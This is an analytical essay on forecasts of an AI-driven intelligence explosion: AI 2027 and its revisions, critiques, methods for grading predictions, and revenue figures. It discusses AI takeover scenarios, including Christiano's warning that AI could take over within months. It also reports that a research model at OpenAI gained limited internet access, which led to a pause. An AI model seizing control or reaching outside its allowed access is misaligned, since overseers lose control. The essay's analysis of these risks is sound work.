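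The last steps depend on guesses about how long people would need to do something nobody has done. For the step to superintelligence, the 80% interval for the time people would need without AI help runs from 2.4 years to a million years. As a result, the 80% interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, a range the scenario's month-by-month story can't show.

### The most likely year and the median

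Kokotajlo and colleagues called 2027 the most likely year, which is different from the median, the year by which they thought the chance reached 50%. A forecast of this kind has a long tail, because AI can't arrive before today but could arrive decades after the most likely year. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and every other year less. The most likely year is 2027, but the median may be 2030 or later. Lifland's forecast had this shape. A scenario that gives every step its most likely length ends even earlier, because most possible surprises are delays.

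The scenario was meant to follow one plausible path to its end. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that people often talk about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. But readers naturally took the date in the title as the prediction. The group later complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Washington Post and other papers had compared the year it previously considered most likely with a new median. That comparison makes the change in its forecast look larger than it was.

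### A critic and a dissenting forecast

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a detailed critique of the first stage. Much of it concerned the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028 whatever its starting value. The required horizon therefore has little effect on the date. Lifland thought a superhuman coder might need a horizon of ten years, 80 times as long as Jurkovic's estimate, but on this curve the difference adds only about eight months. The assumed shape of the curve largely determines the date, and titotal showed that very different curves fit the past data about equally well.

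The critique also found a bug in how the model filled in AI's speed-up between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder. If AI sped up progress 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The bug exaggerated the feedback loop before the milestone and made the predicted date about nine months earlier.

The forecasters paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the corrections together moved the median in the time-horizon model, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters rejected most of the other criticisms. They still expected doublings to get shorter, and thought they should have given this a probability above 45%. They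 argue that the curve must bend upwards at some point because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. This is a reason to expect a bend eventually, but not necessarily before 2028.

They also defended publishing a flawed model, arguing that people have to plan around AI anyway and would otherwise rely on intuition alone. This is reasonable as long as readers know how much intuition the model contains. By the time Mowshowitz wrote *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028.

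FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the same timeline research, had from the start given a much later median date for the superhuman coder, 2033. It also used the RE-Bench method and roughly agreed on when AI would master the benchmark, but it expected the remaining gaps to take much longer, as Schwarz explains in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. The forecasters differed most on how long AI would take to become able to work without tests or other outside feedback. FutureSearch expected this to take 18 months, and the others expected four or five. Schwarz argues that if a project takes people six months, it is hard to see how a company could produce training data for such projects, or check the AI's results, in much less time.

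FutureSearch also added eight months for huge codebases, seven for making the coder fast and cheap, and ten for unforeseen problems, such as getting agents to coordinate. With the extra 14 months for feedback, the differences total more than three years. The dispute is mainly about whether success on tasks with clear scores carries over to tasks without them. Later tests of AI research somewhat support FutureSearch's side, but AI has also taken over coding inside companies faster than we would expect from a median of 2033.

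### The revisions

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these calculations with its AI Futures Model. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, whereas the old time-horizon model, with shortening doublings, had put it in January 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) breaks down the five-year difference:

- Less help from AI before the milestone accounts for about two years. The old model had assumed that software never gets harder to improve, and it had also set AI's speed-up too high.
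- Slower growth in computing power and staff accounts for about one year.
- Counting the computing power needed for experiments accounts for another.
- New estimates of other inputs, mainly the growth of time horizons, account for the last.

Most of the change therefore came from fixing the model rather than from AI falling short of expectations. Takeoff is also slower in the new model. If only AI's research taste improves after full automation, each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, though the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. Models of this kind have erred in both directions. Davidson's earlier model originally put AGI around 2040, but with newer data on chips and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

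Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their own medians for the Automated Coder earlier twice in eight months:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | Less speed-up before coding is automated |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods, using labour uplift and revenue |

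In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which shortened the estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, this change alone brings the estimated arrival date forward by about six months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used a rougher method in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and got similar dates. They calculated that the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if events kept moving at 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace.

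The August update relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simplest version assumes the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With the doubling time of 3.5 months that Kokotajlo derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the same calculation gives November 2027.

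The group described its timelines as little changed, though Kokotajlo's median had moved by more than half a year. It was somewhat encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have leaned towards confirming their existing views. The update also gave very fast takeoffs a lower probability, because the model now included the time needed to retrain AI with each batch of better algorithms.

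The ranges in all these forecasts matter more than the medians. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030.

### The November methods

METR's report on Anthropic changed these forecasts more than anything else in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's model forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated when SAR would arrive, using six methods:

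| Method | What it assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about experiments keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each point on the index adds a growing amount of research speed-up | July or December 2027 |
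| Davidson's toy model | A software-driven intelligence explosion happens | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. This was a large change for Lifland, whose August median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

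The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic's benchmarks, staff surveys and task ratings all overstate what its AI can do, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason. Davidson's toy model also assumes that an explosion occurs, which is the point in dispute. The research taste method is in one way the most cautious, since it leaves out any further speed-up from automation, but it requires an estimate of how good AI's research taste is now. Some direct evidence comes from preliminary P-Zero Research results, cited by Halstead in August, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with answers that evaluators could check.

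The filtered model gives the earliest date. The group runs its model many times with different inputs, keeps only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and finds when those runs reach SAR. The date is early because in most of these runs AI already has good research taste, and automation then speeds up progress further. If the group also requires a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moves later, because this excludes many of the fastest runs, in which the speed-up grows more steeply between those months.

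Filtering out the runs that don't fit METR's rough estimate treats that estimate as a fact. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is about 1.7 and a 96% chance that it is much smaller, and METR's finding is ten times as likely if the larger figure is true. The finding should then raise the chance of the larger figure to about 29%, but filtering raises it to 100%. The forecasters never fully trusted their model, so the chance they gave the larger figure at the start may have been higher than 4%. But a surprise this big also suggests, as they accept, that something in the model is wrong, and filtering won't fix it.

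### How much the date depends on the growth rate

The forecast date can depend heavily on how quickly AI's speedup of progress grows, which nobody can yet measure well. Suppose that in November 2026 AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and that the excess of 0.7 doubles at a steady rate. Progress reaches ten times the old pace when the excess reaches 9, which takes about 3.7 doublings. If the excess doubles every four months, this happens after 15 months, in February 2028. If it doubles every six months, this happens after 22 months, in September 2028, and if it doubles every nine, after 33 months, in August 2029.

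The starting figure is also uncertain. The other rows in this table use the AI-caused speed-ups implied by METR's estimate for all developers and by the top of its range for Anthropic:

| AI's speed-up in November 2026 | Months to a tenfold pace if the excess doubles every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 20 | 29 | 44 |
| 1.7 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| 2.4 | 11 | 16 | 24 |

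The nine cases give dates from October 2027 to July 2030, and each is consistent with some reading of the evidence. The two speed-ups used to filter the AI Futures Model, 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, imply that the excess over 1 doubled every 3.3 months. At that rate, a tenfold pace is a year away. But if the May figure was 1.4, the doubling time is more than seven months and a tenfold pace is more than two years away.

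With a doubling time of six months, the 22 months before progress reached ten times the old pace would bring almost eight years of progress at the old pace, nearly half of it in the last six months. The illustration includes no bottlenecks, so it can't show whether the excess over the old pace would keep doubling. If the excess never grew, progress would stay at 1.7 times the old pace and there would be no explosion.

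### Other forecasters in November 2026

Cotra extrapolates that superintelligence is about a year away, and says openly that this assumes AI's effect on research keeps compounding. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, but considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. The argument depends on AI's contribution to research continuing to grow as it has recently, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for that growth.

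Christiano, whose earlier work argued for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Christiano's November talks and interview, he thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. His dates aren't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's, because he is warning about what might happen rather than giving a median date for superintelligence, and because an AI could become dangerous before it can do all research.

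Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel thinks AI can become very good at AI research while still worse than people at most jobs, because research results are often easy to check. It would then fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, about six years' worth, into one year. The resulting systems would learn in the general way that people do and would soon overtake them. Skill at AI research alone could therefore be enough to start a takeoff, but only if better research on current methods can supply the general learning ability that AI still lacks.

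Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI better than any human expert before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040. These estimates are consistent because he thinks the remaining work could take much longer if the fast route fails. His main doubt about that route, as in the debate with Kokotajlo, is whether the loop could run for long enough.

Mowshowitz is between these positions. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the news justified earlier dates, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. His reason, much like the lesson of the table, is that measurements of past progress are noisy and a small change in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a long way. He concludes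 that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

### What happens if companies slow down

Most of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The 2025 timeline forecast excluded slowdowns by governments or companies, as well as wars, pandemics and major supply problems. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had since been unclear about this, and said its forecasts describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November it stated this condition with its forecast of SAR in 2027, in a post that also called for a pause.

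A forecast that assumes no slowdown leaves out the chance that a slowdown prevents the event. If someone gives SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it, their overall chance is 42%. The difference grows if frightening progress makes a pause more likely, because people are then most likely to intervene in the futures where SAR would arrive earliest.

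OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A pause of less than two weeks at one company can explain a delay of about that length, but not one of a year. A forecast should therefore specify beforehand how long a pause must last, and how many leading companies must join it, for its predicted date to no longer count.

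## Grading a takeoff forecast once its dates have passed

Nobody can yet check whether superintelligence will arrive in late 2027, but a detailed forecast usually includes earlier predictions that people can check. *AI 2027* describes 2025 and 2026 with benchmark scores, company valuations, computing budgets and accounts of what AI agents can do. Comparing these predictions with what happened shows how closely the world is following the scenario's path to takeoff. Graders have reached quite different verdicts, sometimes about the same prediction.

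### The procedure

A grader should make most of the decisions before looking at the results:

1. List all the dated predictions, including the dull ones and those that obviously failed.
2. For each one, write down which source will settle it, on what day, and what result would count as a miss.
3. Separate quantities, such as a benchmark score, from descriptions, such as "agents are unreliable".
4. Turn each quantity into a pace relative to the forecast.
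5. Combine the paces, using weights that don't depend on which predictions did well.
6. Apply the combined pace to the dates still ahead, and state what this assumes.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in roughly this way. They expressed the pace of progress as a multiple of the pace in the scenario, so 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

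SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real problems in open-source software, is an example of how to grade a forecast. The starting score was 72%, and the forecasters expected 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Assuming scores rise in a straight line, this gives a multiplier of 2.5 / 13, or about 0.19.

Another way to grade the same prediction is by how long AI took to reach a given score. By the end of December 2025 the best score was 81%, nine points above the start. If scores in the scenario rise in a straight line, AI gains nine points in 69% of the time it needs for thirteen. If "mid-2025" means the end of June, that is about two months. The real gain took nine months, so the multiplier is 0.23. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the multiplier is 0.38. The prediction was much too optimistic on either reading,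 but the later deadline raises the multiplier by more than half.

Other forecasters made a similar mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on this benchmark by the end of the year. Comparing forecasts helps separate errors specific to one forecast from errors that nearly everyone made.

### The February 2026 grades

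Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They graded most of the descriptions as on pace. The table shows some of the main hits and misses.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
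| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Agents sold as personal assistants | Available but not widely used | Correct |
| Coding agents | Useful but unreliable | Broadly correct |

The 65% depends on how the forecasters combined their results. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, depending on the method. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The figures differ partly because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace.

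Suppose all seven compute predictions have a multiplier of 1, and the other eight, spread over four categories, have a multiplier of 0.5. The average over predictions is 0.73, but the average over the five categories is 0.6. The compute predictions are also correlated, because a company that builds its data centres on time will meet several of them at once. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average, which gave them a worse grade, because they were more certain about how much compute companies would have than about what AI could do with it. That choice seems right for a forecast about capabilities.

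The grade for a single category can also change quickly. The forecasters gave the valuation prediction a multiplier of 0.44, but a few months later Lifland wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that valuations were about on trend. Company valuations change in large steps, when investors put in money, so the grade depends a lot on the day someone calculates it.

The time-horizon grade depended on which version of the forecast the graders used. The 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the forecasters first published, which contained an error. A critic can reasonably use the published graph, since readers saw it, but someone testing the model should use the corrected curve. Graders should say which one they used.

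### From a pace to a date

The forecasters' calculation assumes that everything in the scenario takes longer by the same factor:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

The number 2025.25 stands for the start of April 2025, when they published the scenario. They treat the takeoff as lasting from the beginning of 2027, when AI can do all the coding, to the end of that year, when it becomes superintelligent. At 65% of the scenario's pace:

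- The takeoff starts at 2025.25 + 1.75 / 0.65 = 2027.94, or December 2027.
- It ends at 2025.25 + 2.75 / 0.65 = 2029.48, or June 2029.

This reproduces their range of late 2027 to mid-2029. Starting from March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario, moves the first date to spring 2028. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues likewise said that at 65% of the pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028.

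The forecasters also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. Adjusting for this slowdown with the AI Futures Model moved the predicted takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the estimated pace to roughly 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo took about 75% as a single figure. The same formula gives these dates:

| Pace relative to *AI 2027* | Takeoff starts | Superintelligence |
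|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Some of the rise from 65% came from changing the list of predictions. For the August grading, the group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench prediction, which was one of the worst misses. It also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it means the new figure can't be compared directly with the old one. Grading only the remaining predictions on both dates would show how much of the rise was real.

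The group's largest error in August concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the group had chosen to measure it. The forecasters thought AI was much more prominent than a year earlier and wondered whether they had picked a bad measure. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader replied that the survey deserved more trust than the impressions of people who spend their time among others interested in AI. One forecaster agreed, for anyone with no other evidence, and relayed the point that public attention doesn't make AI improve faster or slower. Public attention therefore belongs in a grade of the whole scenario but not in a pace used to calculate dates. Leaving it out would have made those dates earlier.

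### Behind the scenario, then five months ahead of it

The February grade for AI's contribution to AI research was by far the most disputed. The forecasters gave it a multiplier of 0.17. Second Thoughts argued that this contribution was the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% mainly reflected measures further from real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data centres.

Kokotajlo replied that the low figure came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point. When the group wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed developers down, and the group overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. By the time of the grading, its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year.

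Suppose forecasters believe AI makes research 1.3 times as fast in April and predict 1.5 times by December. They later decide that the true figures were 1.1 in April and 1.3 in December. The speed-up rose by 0.2, as they predicted, but measuring from their original April estimate would show no progress. Kokotajlo is right that a multiplier of 0.17 doesn't mean AI was improving at 17% of the expected rate. But the critic also has a point, because in this example AI progress is nine months behind the forecast at the end of the year.

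Nine months after the February grading, progress on the same part of the forecast seemed to be ahead of schedule. Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and that this had happened five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, they used a model to approximate the scenario's path and found that it reached 1.7 around April 2027.

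They had to recreate the path because many of the scenario's own figures describe algorithmic progress, which is only part of overall progress. In the scenario's early 2026, for example, OpenBrain makes a week and a half's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The April 2027 date therefore comes from the recreated path, and the forecasters did not write it down in 2025.

A forecast can be ahead on the research speed-up and behind on most other measures because the measures track different things. Valuations and computing budgets reflect the size of the industry, benchmark scores reflect what a model can do, and the speed-up reflects how useful AI is to researchers. Anthropic's models may help more with research than the forecasters expected from models at their level. The grades also cover different periods. The February grade stopped at the end of 2025, before the models that impressed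 Anthropic's staff most.

Even so, the change is suspiciously large. If both estimates are right, the speed-up at the end of 2025 was only at the level the forecasters had originally expected for April 2025, but by November 2026 it had reached the scenario's level for April 2027. That would be two years of the scenario in about ten months. AI did become much more useful to researchers in 2026, but the February estimate was probably also too low, the November one too high, or both.

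The November result depends heavily on METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were only 1.3 times. If algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of progress, then even if AI caused all of that speed-up, algorithms would be improving only about 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, which is OpenBrain's level in early 2026. The world would then be more than half a year behind the scenario on this measure instead of five months ahead.

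The five-month lead also shouldn't be put into the formula for dates, because one fast measure doesn't mean that the whole scenario is running early. Reaching an April 2027 level in early November 2026 means covering 24 months of the scenario in 19, a multiplier of about 1.26. The formula would then put full coding automation in August 2026, but as far as anyone outside the companies knows, that month passed without it.

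### Where outside graders disagree

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside check, gave a more favorable result than the forecasters' own check. It found that everything due by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and estimated that the world was about one month behind the scenario. Five months of predicted progress had therefore taken about six, a multiplier of about 0.83. At that pace, events that the scenario places in January 2027 would happen in May 2027. The finding depends on what "essentially" means, since the best SWE-bench score was still below the mid-2025 prediction at the end of the year.

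A larger independent effort, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, sorted 53 predictions into six groups in April 2026:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's creator, who has no connection to the forecasters, uses AI agents to collect evidence and approves each change of status by hand. In the headline result, 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) are confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the nine that could not yet have failed raises the share to 61%, and also excluding the "emerging" group raises it to 87%. Because the share depends so much on which predictions are counted, the full table is more useful than any single percentage.

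The creator also sees predictions about risk coming true early and predictions about capability coming true late. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown security flaws by itself. The creator matches it to Agent-2, a model from early 2027 in the scenario, and calls it about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) instead quotes a passage set in late 2025, in which training in coding and web browsing also makes Agent-1 a good hacker. Compared with that passage, Mythos was a few months late. The graders agree about what Mythos did but compare it with different fictional models.

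The pattern may also come from how the predictions were worded. Most of the capability predictions are numbers, which can clearly miss, whereas many of the risk predictions are descriptions, which a grader can match to events loosely. For example, FutureSearch compares the scenario's sidelining of "AI safety sympathizers" with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a judge later blocked. The two cases have something in common, but the first involves individuals and the second a whole company. FutureSearch's forecaster admits that it is hard to measure how accurate a story is. After finding many such parallels, the forecaster moved the expected date of a superhuman coder only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

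Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog challenged several of the descriptive grades in February. The forecasters had marked AI's ability to help make biological weapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. One reader objected that the companies had acted as a precaution, and that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stronger protection. Another reader took a prediction that models would be "frequently updated" to mean retraining every day or week. Kokotajlo answered that the scenario doesn't include this kind of continual learning until early 2027. Both disputes would have been easier to settle if the forecast had stated what evidence would count.

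Even careful forecasters write ambiguous predictions. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction seemed to have clearly failed, but the forecaster was less sure after checking. For predictions like this, forecasters should specify in advance whether a paper counts if AI finds the proof and people write it up, and whether the journal must publish the paper or only accept it.

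### Two scorecards of "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected an intelligence explosion to follow between 2027 and 2029.

Claude used web searches to do the main analysis for a March 2026 scorecard, and Google's Gemini criticised it in two rounds. A person supplied the prompts and framing. The first version gave little attention to the rivalry between the United States and China, which a reader considered the essay's most important claim. The compiler agreed and added a section about it. An AI can check many claims quickly, but checking more of the listed claims would not have fixed this gap.

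An AI's grade isn't necessarily independent either. When someone had GPT-5.4 Pro regrade *AI 2027* that same month, it started from the forecasters' figure for pace, 65%, and adjusted it to 70%. The agreement between the two figures is therefore little evidence that either is right.

Another person published a second scorecard of the essay in mid-2026, also with a lot of help from Claude. Of the eight predictions it covers, the three about AI's skill at office work, the growth of effective compute and the scale of investment were on track. Two still had time left, two were too early to grade, and one was wrong. The grader also stated what evidence would change the verdicts.

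The grader marked as wrong the prediction that open models, which anyone can download, would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret algorithms. The grader pointed out that the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. A reader replied that this was still far behind, and that investors clearly thought secrecy protected the leaders. The grader conceded that the leaders could keep an advantage even if open models didn't fade, but still judged the narrower claim, that open models would fade, to be wrong. The grader would reopen the question if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. They mostly disagreed about which claim to grade, and splitting the prediction in two before grading would have avoided much of the argument.

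### Grading the scenario or the forecasters

A pace of 65% means that the world moved more slowly than the scenario, but not necessarily more slowly than the forecasters expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", with about a four in five chance that events would go more slowly.

Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Steady progress toward reaching that milestone in mid-2030, instead of March 2027, would have given a multiplier of about 0.37. A measured pace of 0.65 is therefore faster than Lifland's forecast implied, if the delay is spread evenly. If Lifland expected most of the delay to come from late obstacles, the early multiplier should have been closer to 1. A fair grade would use the probabilities the forecasters gave for each event, but the scenario gives only one course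 of events.

Forecasters who grade themselves know best what they meant, but they also have reputations to protect. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their forecast in February, they chose the averaging method that gave the lower score, and they graded AI's contribution to research against their original starting point even though this made them look worse. But they left out a miss. A reader noticed that the public was getting new models about a month after the companies had them, whereas the scenario seemed to suggest a delay of at least four months. One of the forecasters agreed and had forgotten to mention it.

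Sometimes a grader is too generous without hiding anything. In August the AI Futures Project checked its prediction that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind. One version of its post puts the measured gap at four months and another at seven, and in both the group called the prediction basically right. Either verdict is defensible, but the group should have decided beforehand how large an error it would accept.

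### How much the early dates say about a takeoff

A commenter on Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which progress continues fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. All the dates that had passed by December 2026 belong to the first story. Likewise, the two predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay that are still too early to grade are the intelligence explosion and what superintelligence does afterwards.

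The blog's writer claimed that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower change make the same predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland objected that useful evidence should appear before then, though it may be hard to interpret. The writer then softened the claim to say the predictions do not differ much.

The formula for dates stretches the takeoff along with everything else, so at a pace of 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff lasts about eighteen months. But the length of a takeoff depends on how strong the feedback loop is after AI takes over research. The pace of valuations or benchmark scores in 2025 is poor evidence about that. Coding could become fully automated two years late and still lead to a takeoff as fast as the scenario's, or become automated on time without leading to a takeoff.

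Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction about the November evidence in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow.

凤凰网 suggests testing more directly whether AI's help with coding and experiments brings the next model sooner, and then whether that model shortens the round after it. A forecaster who expects a takeoff in 2027 could predict now how many months a named company will take between one model and the next. If the company published when its staff began using each new model, graders could check the first interval long before the forecast date for superintelligence.

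## Comparing forecasts with how fast AI is deployed

An AI company could release new models at shorter and shorter intervals while most offices, hospitals and factories carried on much as before. The software loop runs on the company's own chips, data and staff, so the speed of deployment, meaning how quickly AI comes into use in firms, public services and daily life, neither confirms nor refutes a claim about the loop.

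*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes this gap in its scenario. In late 2026, the US Defense Department buys more from OpenBrain, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the integration. AI has taken some jobs and created others, and people disagree about whether it will matter more than smartphones. OpenBrain automates its research within the following year. Slow government adoption in December 2026 would therefore fit the scenario, even if sceptics cite it as evidence against a fast takeoff.

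Slow deployment counts against claims that AI will change the economy or physical technology within months, including the fast view on Cotra's measure of physical progress. For change to come that quickly, firms, laboratories and regulators would have to act quickly on designs produced by AI. How long they take with today's AI is the best available evidence of how long they will take in future, though better AI might shorten the process.

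Deployment can also affect the loop indirectly, by bringing in money for chips and perhaps by supplying experience that models need. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the case for slow change, asks what would follow if nobody could develop AGI in isolation from the real world. If models needed feedback from places like hospitals and building sites to keep improving, the pace of customer adoption would limit how fast an AI company could progress.

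### Revenue forecasts and outcomes

Revenue is the easiest measure of deployment to compare with a forecast. Todd prefers it to any benchmark because customers have to decide that the product is worth paying for, which makes revenue the hardest to game.

Most forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. *AI 2027* put the leading company's annual revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey predicted only about half of the leading companies' actual combined revenue. Cotra, who took the same survey in December 2024, somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue, which is the reverse of the usual belief that people underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness. Cotra's median forecast for the companies' combined annual revenue in December 2026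 was $110 billion.

The newest figures come from Anthropic's filings for its share sale. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. Revenue then rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, according to an amended filing described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The OpenAI figure in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) is less certain because it comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg.

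| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: leading company's revenue for the whole of 2026 | $35 billion | Anthropic had $33.3 billion after nine months |
| *AI 2027*: leading company's yearly rate in 2026 | $55 billion | Anthropic at $68 billion in the third quarter |
| Cotra: combined yearly rate in December 2026 | $110 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic at $108 billion in the third quarter |

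The yearly rates in the last column are third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Calculated this way, revenue is higher than *AI 2027* projected, although progress is behind the scenario on most of its other measures.

Anthropic's accounting method makes its revenue look somewhat larger than OpenAI's method would. When customers buy its models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share, as You and Bye (2026) explain in *An update on AI's most important number*. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies would have to keep about 40% of these sales for Anthropic's revenue rate, counted OpenAI's way, to fall below the scenario's $55 billion.

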